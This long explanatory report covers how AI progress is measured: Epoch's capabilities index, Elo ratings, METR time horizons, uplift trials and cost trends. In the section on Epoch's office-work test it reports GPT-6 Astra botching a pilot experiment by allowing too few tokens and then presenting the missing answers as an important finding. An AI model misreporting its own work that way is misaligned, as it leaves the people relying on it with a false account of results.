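Item response theory is a family of statistical models for comparing students who answered different questions. Their raw percentages aren't directly comparable, because 60% on a hard exam may be a better result than 70% on an easy one. The models give each student an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty on the same scale. The gap between the two determines the student's chance of answering correctly.

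Suppose a student scores 73% on exam X and 50% on exam Y. Her log-odds are 1 and 0, so with a slope of 1, exam Y is one unit harder. Ana sat only X and scored 70%, and Ben sat only Y and scored 60%. Their log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41. Adding one unit for the harder exam puts Ben at 1.41, well ahead of Ana, so he would probably have scored about 80% on X.

The comparison between Ana and Ben depends entirely on the student who sat both exams. If she did worse than usual on Y, the estimate of Ben's ability will be too high. Examiners therefore want many students, or many shared questions, to connect any two exams.

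### How the ECI works

Epoch AI treats models as students and whole benchmarks as questions. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), the logistic formula already used for saturation, where C is the model's capability (published as its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark is hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, so Epoch AI has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

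The data cover 264 models and 59 benchmarks, though most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's best score across effort settings and providers. Software then finds thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce the known scores well. A model's ECI is its average capability across those sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

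The fit also allows each benchmark its own amount of noise, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 points around an expected 50%, they scatter by 6 points around an expected 90%. The fit doesn't use release dates, companies or computing power, so it doesn't force newer models to score higher.

The scores alone cannot fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every plausible set and rescales the rest to match. These two models have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the interval is about two points wide for GPT-5.1 and nine for the original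 GPT-4.

The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes a rough plan to keep these two values as benchmarks changed. The post assigned the 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort, but Epoch's data from the end of 2025 assign it to GPT-5 at high effort.

A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after the corrections for guessing and faulty answer keys. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. Epoch's list of included benchmarks and its FAQ give a looser rule of four scores of any size. The stricter rule makes more sense, because four scores of 98% would show that a model was above the level of those benchmarks but not how far above.

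### Two benchmarks with different slopes

WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. In an example from Epoch AI, both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

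The last row follows from the formula. A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and a score of 80% has log-odds of +1.39, so the distance between them on the scale is 2.77 divided by the slope. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, frontier models would go from 20% to 80% in about two and a half years on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI.

ARC-AGI is much better than WeirdML at detecting a small improvement, until scores approach 100%. Near the middle of each benchmark's curve, a typical two-month gain of 2.3 ECI points raises the expected score by about 12 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. But a model at 173, the current top of the index, should score 99.7% on ARC-AGI and 90% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would still show a difference between it and a slightly weaker model.

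### Why published values change

A model's ECI can change even if nobody reruns it on the benchmarks it was already tested on. Suppose a model scores 75% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 60% on one with ARC-AGI's slope, and both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4. The first score alone would give the model an ECI of 159.1, and the second alone would give 147.3. The ECI with the smallest squared error across both scores is 148.9. It is closer to the ARC-AGI figure because that slope is steeper, so each point of capability changes the score more.

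The model then scores 40% on a third benchmark, which has ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty of 155.4. That result alone implies an ECI of 153.5, and the best fit to all three results is about 151.5. Adding the third result raises the model's ECI by 2.6 points, more than the gain from many new releases.

Refitting also revises difficulties and slopes, so a new benchmark can shift the scores of models that never took it. The anchors can move the whole scale as well. If GPT-5 does unexpectedly well on a new benchmark, its underlying capability estimate rises, but its published score is fixed at 150, so the rest of the scale contracts. If GPT-5's underlying lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet grows by 5%, a model at 170 falls to 168.1. Frontier models now score well above both anchors, which makes them increasingly sensitive to this effect.

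Comparing Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025 (in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*) with its data from September 2026 shows how large real revisions are.

| Model | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 151.7 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
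| Phi-1.5 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

Most frontier models moved by about a point, which was enough to put GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Revisions of this size hardly affect a comparison across a year. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023, rose by about six points but stayed well within its first interval of 33 to 100.

### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

The index is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the scale using least squares, the simpler method in the example above, and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

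Ho and colleagues checked the fit by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability values also correlated with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. A straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, fitted on 60% of the models, explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

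The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line gave a forecast of 4.4 units by October 2028, which the paper converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks (2.6 to 30). The paper's conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 48 weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks around the clock. The 17 weeks are closer to the second figure, so they seem to be calendar weeks.

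A year of the forecast has passed, long enough for a first check. Matching the paper's values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to ECI scores of 130 and 150 makes one of the paper's units equal to about 24 ECI points. The same conversion puts GPT-4.5 at 136.7 and o3 at 146.7, within a point of their current scores, so it seems accurate enough for this check. The forecast then implies a top score of about 167 for late November 2026. The actual top score is 173, roughly five months ahead of the forecast.

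Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, because they considered that date close to the worst case for a simple extrapolation. The forecast was slightly below the following year's results.

### Detecting an acceleration

If AI systems began to automate AI research, progress might speed up suddenly, and Epoch AI hopes the method could give an early warning. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true answer. They created models whose capability growth doubled at a certain date, generated noisy benchmark scores for them, and fitted the scale. Then they fitted two straight lines to the frontier, joined wherever the fit was best, and counted an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

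With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method always caught it, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further.

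On the real data, the best-fitting breakpoint was around April 2024. The pace was 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it, an increase by a factor of 1.95, just under the twofold threshold. Epoch AI found a similar 90% acceleration on the ECI, and a smaller 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

Epoch AI calculated the newer figures, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, differently, by drawing a separate frontier for each kind of model. The two frontiers overlap from September 2024 to February 2025, so dividing 14 by 6 does not give the change in pace at any one date. Both analyses indicate that progress sped up sometime in 2024.

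### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI fitted its latest trend to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and extended it to the start of 2027. The rows below from September 2026 onward therefore compare scores with a projection Epoch made before it had those scores.

| Model | Release (2026) | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
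| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.6 | 163.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | around September 1 | 164 | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 166 | 165 |
| Current leader | November | 173 | 168 |

The September scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead, according to Hong's November 2026 assessment of both models for Epoch AI. Epoch's 90% range for a record-setting model in mid-November was about 165 to 174, so a score of 173 is high but within that range.

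In this table, the frontier was two points below the trend in August and five points above it in November. Yearly gains are much steadier. The frontier was at 136.6 in mid-November 2024, 153.1 a year later and 173 now, so it gained about 16 points in the first year and 20 in the second. About one point of the second gain could come from refitting, because GPT-5.6 Sol was at 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's.

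### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Pairwise ratings, in which judges pick the better of two answers, link models through common opponents instead of common tests. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts the results from the difference in ratings:

A's expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

This is the same logistic curve, with the opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a 200-point lead to winning 76%. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 200, A should beat C in 85% of comparisons, even if no judge has compared them.

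Gaps at the frontier are often modest when expressed as win rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 90 points on long business projects, which corresponds to 63% of wins. On a test of building 3D scenes, described in EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Fable 5.2 led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 67 points, or about 60% of wins. Sonnet 5.5 led Opus 5.5 by two points, or about 50% of wins, and the intervals on these ratings are more than 50 points wide.

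Ratings drift because only the differences between them matter. In the classic Elo system, the winner of each game takes points from the loser, so the total changes only when a new player joins with the standard starting rating. Suppose two equal models have 1000 points each, and a new model also starts at 1000 but is really 400 points stronger. After enough games, the new model has 1267 points and the two old models have 867 each, although their answers haven't changed. If a fourth model then joins, another 400 points stronger, the old models' ratings fall again.

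| Models in the pool | Top rating, newcomers start at 1000 | Top rating, an old model fixed at 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal models | 1000 | 1000 |
| Plus one that is 400 points stronger | 1267 | 1400 |
| Plus another, 400 points stronger again | 1500 | 1800 |

The true step is 400 points each time, but the top rating rises by only 267 and then 233. A leaderboard that recalculates all ratings together but keeps their average at 1000 produces the same numbers. Anyone who judges the pace of progress by the top rating would see a slowdown that did not happen. The size of the error depends on how many weak models are in the pool.

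Fixing an anchor model solves this until the frontier has moved so far ahead that the anchor almost never wins. Against a model 800 points stronger, it wins about once in a hundred comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 175 points, compared with 35 for two equal models. The leaderboard then has to connect the anchor to the frontier through a series of intermediate models, and errors build up along the way, as they do in a chained index.

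How often each pair of models meets can also distort the ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, the models get equal ratings. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, A is rated about 40 points above C, even though C usually beats A. New models every few weeks keep changing the mix of opponents, so a model's rating can move even if no existing model or judge changes.

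Epoch AI says it leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Pairwise comparisons are more useful for tasks without an answer key, such as writing or design.

### Capability has no natural scale

The data do not require a 10-point ECI jump to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, although Epoch describes it that way. Someone could shrink each point above 137 to 6/14 of a point and adjust every benchmark's curve to match, without changing any predicted score. Reasoning models would then progress at about 6 points a year instead of 14, and the acceleration would disappear.

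The choice of scale therefore comes from the formula. Epoch's version treats equal gains in capability as equal gains in log-odds on any given benchmark. On the redrawn scale, every benchmark's curve would need a kink at the same place, while on Epoch's scale a single smooth curve fits dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty. That simplicity is a reason to prefer Epoch's scale, but it does not show that a point near 170 is worth as much to users as a point near 130.

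The match with time horizons is further support, because hours of work have a meaning outside the index. At the ECI's launch, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This evidence has become less independent because METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks used to fit the index.

Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to reach that level in March. Stretching the scale would not change this lag, because it changes the gaps between models but not their order. Lags in months are a good choice for comparing companies or countries, but they don't measure how fast the frontier is moving.

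The published intervals are calculated assuming the formula is right. They cover noise in the scores but not uncertainty from the choice of curve and benchmarks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### One number for many skills

If a single value captured each model's capability, a model that beat another on one benchmark would beat it on all of them, apart from noise. But Epoch AI found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

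Greg Burnham of Epoch analyzed nearly the same data with principal components analysis, which looks for a few patterns that explain most of the variation, and found two. One resembles the ECI, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

Epoch publishes separate indexes by subject, scaled so that a model scoring 160 in mathematics does as well in that subject as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Different models can lead different subjects in the same week. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

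Other researchers have rebuilt the index with four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. Their version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. However, only about 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs gave different results until the researchers added assumptions. One was that each new release in a family of models usually improves on the last. This assumption helps pin down the skills, but it also builds in some of the progress the scale is supposed to measure.

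A strong general factor is also less informative than it looks. Even if coding and mathematics were unrelated skills, their scores would be correlated across models because both have improved every year. The single number should work best for comparing models released a year or more apart, because nearly every skill has improved in that time. It is weakest for rival models released in the same month, which are the ones people most often use it to compare.

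### Companies influence which tests exist

Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch runs 13 itself, 32 come from outside leaderboards, and AI companies report the scores on the other 14. Companies may leave out bad results, while Epoch and the leaderboards publish theirs whether good or bad. The 14 company-reported benchmarks are mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so any bias from this mainly affects models from 2023 and 2024.

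It is harder to correct for companies tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models could be larger than the index shows.

Companies also create some of the tests. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified and GDPval, which are both in the index, and Google DeepMind paid for the Rosetta Stone research. This doesn't show that the results are biased, but it does give the largest companies some say in what counts as capability.

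The number of tests in a subject also affects its weight in the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because the fit uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions. The index includes two levels of FrontierMath as well as MATH Level 5, Mock AIME and ProofBench, so mathematics has considerable weight. The more realistic tests of office work are fewer and newer.

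The ECI compares models with each other, and no score on it marks the level at which a model can do a job. This may help explain a result from Hong, who gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

In its launch post, Epoch announced plans to let users choose their own benchmarks and see how the results changed. Anthropic has built its own version, an internal index described in a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have been tested on both Epoch's and Anthropic's benchmarks, so the two scales are only loosely connected, and an ECI from Anthropic should not be plotted on the same chart as one from Epoch.

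## Measuring with task length, working time and cost

The ECI gets its unit from two anchor models, so a manager can learn very little from a ten-point gain about what a new model could do for her. Some evaluators therefore measure the length of task a model can complete, the working time it saves people, or the cost of a given result. These measures use hours of human work or dollars, which mean the same thing whichever tests an evaluator uses, though changing the tests can still change the numbers.

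### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is a sensible measure because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one. METR also reported that year that human working time predicts a model's success well.

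To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the models and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task of about eight hours that involves writing code for graphics chips to speed up a Python tool that tests trading strategies. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed when checking the task for faults.

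The model then attempts each task six times, with a set of tools and limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Programs check whether each attempt succeeded, and reviewers look through suspicious attempts. Some results depend on how METR scores attempts in which the model broke the rules.

Next, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

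Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is the same kind as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours and a b of 0.9 should succeed on 92% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 22% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 51 minutes. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons. The 99% horizon would be about a minute and a half, but METR doesn't report one because estimating it would take many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the result.

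A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up.

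METR's task times also come from contractors who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer would finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

### The new tasks of January 2026

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In January 2026, METR replaced it with version 1.1, which added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and has 228 in total. This was a rebasing, like the ones at Artificial Analysis, but METR did not have to convert old points into new ones because both versions report hours.

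GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 48% with the new task suite and a later correction. If horizons double every four months, that equals a little over two months of progress. This hardly matters in a comparison across two years, but it is larger than many of the gains between releases.

The estimated trend seems to have changed far more, but mostly because the new estimate starts later. METR's original figure, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. With version 1.1, the figure for growth since 2024 was a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR had already noted in its original report that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though it had only six models to go on. The new tasks therefore mostly confirmed an acceleration that the old ones had suggested.

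News reports don't always distinguish between the two. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the "original plot".

### Running out of long tasks

Task length has no upper limit in principle, but a task suite can only measure it up to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Contractors took eight hours or less to finish most of the original tasks that determined the horizons, and by February 2026 even the expanded suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

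Estimating the 50% point requires some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Once a model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, there are almost no tasks that it usually fails, so a very long horizon fits the data nearly as well as a moderate one.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR's task suite has few very long tasks and METR more often has to guess how long those tasks take people.

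The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. By the central estimates, the horizon doubled in two months, but the data are also compatible with almost no change and with a 13-fold increase.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. This lower bound is enough to show that the frontier had moved well past the models of 2025, but it can't be used to measure the next improvement.

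Frequent releases also leave gaps in METR's measurements. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and several people have to review flagged runs. METR does not promise to cover every notable model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon. The running maximum of time horizons therefore omits some models that may have raised it, and a flat stretch on the chart may only mean that METR has not measured any new models.

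### How much the hours depend on the analysis

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redoes the analysis without that assumption.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons | Effect on doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider | Under 10% |
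| Take account of people who failed | 28–47% longer | Under 10% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | Under 10% |

METR averages only the successful attempts, which explains the second row. The people who failed would mostly have needed longer, so the true lengths are greater than the recorded ones.

The doubling time barely changes because it depends on the ratio between horizons, which stays the same when an error multiplies every task's length by the same factor. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could really be five or 28 hours, but Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon would shift in the same proportion.

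An error that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. For instance, METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Suppose the times for one-hour tasks are right but a typical professional would need 23 hours for the tasks recorded as 16. The increase from one hour to a recorded 16 would then be 4.5 doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be 11% shorter than the measured one.

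*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, using the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. METR instead assumes a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Fithian's curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

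On METR's original figures, the horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 to two hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. A little over half of those doublings came below the 30-minute mark, where each one took less underlying improvement. All growth since GPT-5 has been above that mark. So if the doubling time has stayed the same or shortened, underlying improvement has recently been faster than the doublings alone suggest.

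GPT-5 can do tasks 5,400 times longer than those GPT-2 could do, three hours compared with two seconds. Understanding AI's article calls them 5,400 times "harder", but the ratio measures length, not difficulty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size. That applies to the time horizon too, but its unit has the advantage that people can argue about it from experience.

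### METR's update of November 20, 2026

The next version of the chart came out on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than any in the earlier suite. It found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

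Timing people on long tasks is difficult partly because it is expensive. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt a 100-hour task, that one task would cost $30,000, and some of the three might fail. METR has instead estimated how long some of its longest tasks would take people, which makes the top of the scale less certain than the bottom.

The other difficulty is that many long tasks have no clear right answer. A program can check whether code runs faster, but not whether a research direction was a good choice. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when success is easy to check, and it has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. A suite of only checkable tasks therefore tests models on the kind of work their training helps most with.

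METR tested this with tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Newsroom America's summary, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

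A time horizon from the new suite still doesn't show how long a judgment task a model can handle. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons at any one date. If the same is true of judgment tasks, the chart's doubling time may apply to other work even though its horizons in hours do not. So far this is only a reasonable guess.

### Time horizons inside companies

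METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Human maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests, for reasons such as code quality. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the design of METR's benchmark isn't good enough for its role as the leading indicator of AI progress.

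In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's ratios are probably too pessimistic about METR's own measurements, because METR did not measure the longer horizons in the comparison. Those horizons come from extending METR's chart with ECI scores, beyond the range the old suite could check. The ratios therefore mix errors in the extension with the gap between clean tasks and messy ones. The 80% point is also sensitive to how quickly success falls with task length. If success falls slowly, as it might in messy work where even short tasks sometimes fail for odd reasons, the 80% point will be very short even when the 50% point is not.

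METR's time horizons could also be far too long for real work while its doubling time is about right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% figure puts the 50% point at very roughly three hours, far below the 16 hours and more on METR's chart. If success at OpenAI fell with task length as it does on the example curve above (b = 0.9), the horizon would have grown 3.2-fold in seven months, doubling about every four months, much like METR's. But the slope is only an assumption, and Naam finds much slower growth at the 80% point between June and October than the charts predict.

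### How much working time a newer model saves

A direct way to value a new model is to measure how much sooner people finish their work with it. METR used to do this by comparing developers working with and without AI. Its first trial found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. The follow-up suggested that newer models speed developers up, but by then the method no longer worked.

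Some developers declined to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to do them without it. METR (2026) concluded that it was probably missing the heaviest users of AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from taking part. Many developers now run several agents at once on different tasks, which makes it hard to measure exactly how long any one task took.

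A pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids several of these problems by giving everyone an AI and the same task. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a particular kind of data.

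The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The two models came out about four months apart, so if the speed-up grew at a steady rate, it would double roughly every five months.

The similarity between this figure and the doubling time of the horizons means little, because the pilot used only one task. That task was scored automatically, and current models do best on tasks of that kind. METR also publishes such notes after less review than its main research. The pilot counted only active human time, so the figure doesn't measure how long the models ran or what they cost.

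The pilot's speed-up also depends on the performance level at which it is measured. It is eight hours divided by the time the Fable 5 group took to reach the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour level. If the Opus 4.6 group had almost stopped improving by the sixth hour, six hours would be the fairer figure for the older model, and the speed-up would be about 1.4. This problem mostly goes away on tasks where people keep making progress until the end. Evaluators could report the speed-up at several performance levels to show how much it depends on the level chosen.

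Still, the design suits a stream of releases. Each round's new model could serve as the older model in the next round, on the same task, and multiplying the ratios would compare the latest model with the first. Each round would need people who are new to the task, and the evaluators would eventually have to move to a harder task, with one round that uses both.

### Epoch's own office work

Epoch AI measures AI against a different fixed point, the standard it expects of its employees. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded this into a regular test in *We tried to automate Epoch*, with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades the AI's output on the same list of requirements as a human employee's. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task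 over to AI.

In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues caution that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier requirements first. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for changes.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a graph with far too much on it. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. METR's update, which used different tasks and graders, also found that models did better on checkable tasks than on tasks requiring judgment.

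No model met the standard in Hong's November round either, although the ECI frontier had risen by seven points since September. An index can therefore gain half a year's worth of points while models still can't take over any jobs, just as a student can improve from 40% to 60% on an exam and still fail because the pass mark is 90%.

A pass mark also makes progress look sudden, and retiring the tasks AI has mastered can hide progress. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. This was the clearest sign of progress in the exercise, but removing the task lowers the average. If five tasks average 65% and a sixth is at 100%, all six average 71%, and dropping the sixth brings the average back to 65%. A better measure over time is the number of original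 tasks AI has taken over, including those Epoch has retired.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

An analyst can measure how fast the price of a given score is falling by choosing a test and a score, then tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches that score over time. A saturated test works well for this because the top models don't need to differ in their scores.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) puts the average fall in price at about 13-fold a year, which means the price halves every three and a quarter months. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Under 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

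The price in that example fell much faster than the average, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. That is a factor of 750, or more than 80-fold a year. This is probably because few models could score 75% in January 2025, and the first models to reach a score are usually expensive. Prices then drop quickly as smaller models catch up, so the measured fall is faster for a recently achieved score than for an old one.

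Earlier estimates varied even more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch finding that the price per token at a fixed performance level may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites work that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, though both test competition mathematics.

Price per token is a weaker measure than the cost of a correct answer, because reasoning models use many more tokens on each question. A model with half the price per token that uses four times as many tokens costs twice as much per question. The cost of a correct answer is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, so if an attempt costs two cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs four cents. This assumes that the user can spot wrong answers for free, which is a fair assumption in mathematics but much less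 so in legal research.

Falling prices can also make progress look faster than it is. A small model may reach the fixed score because its training data included the old test's questions, or because its makers tuned it for that kind of question, without matching the older, larger model's wider ability. A score of 75% may therefore not reflect the same ability in both years. Analysts can guard against this by comparing both models on a newer test.

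### Perplexity as a yardstick

Hours and dollars still depend on somebody choosing tasks. Perplexity needs only text. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

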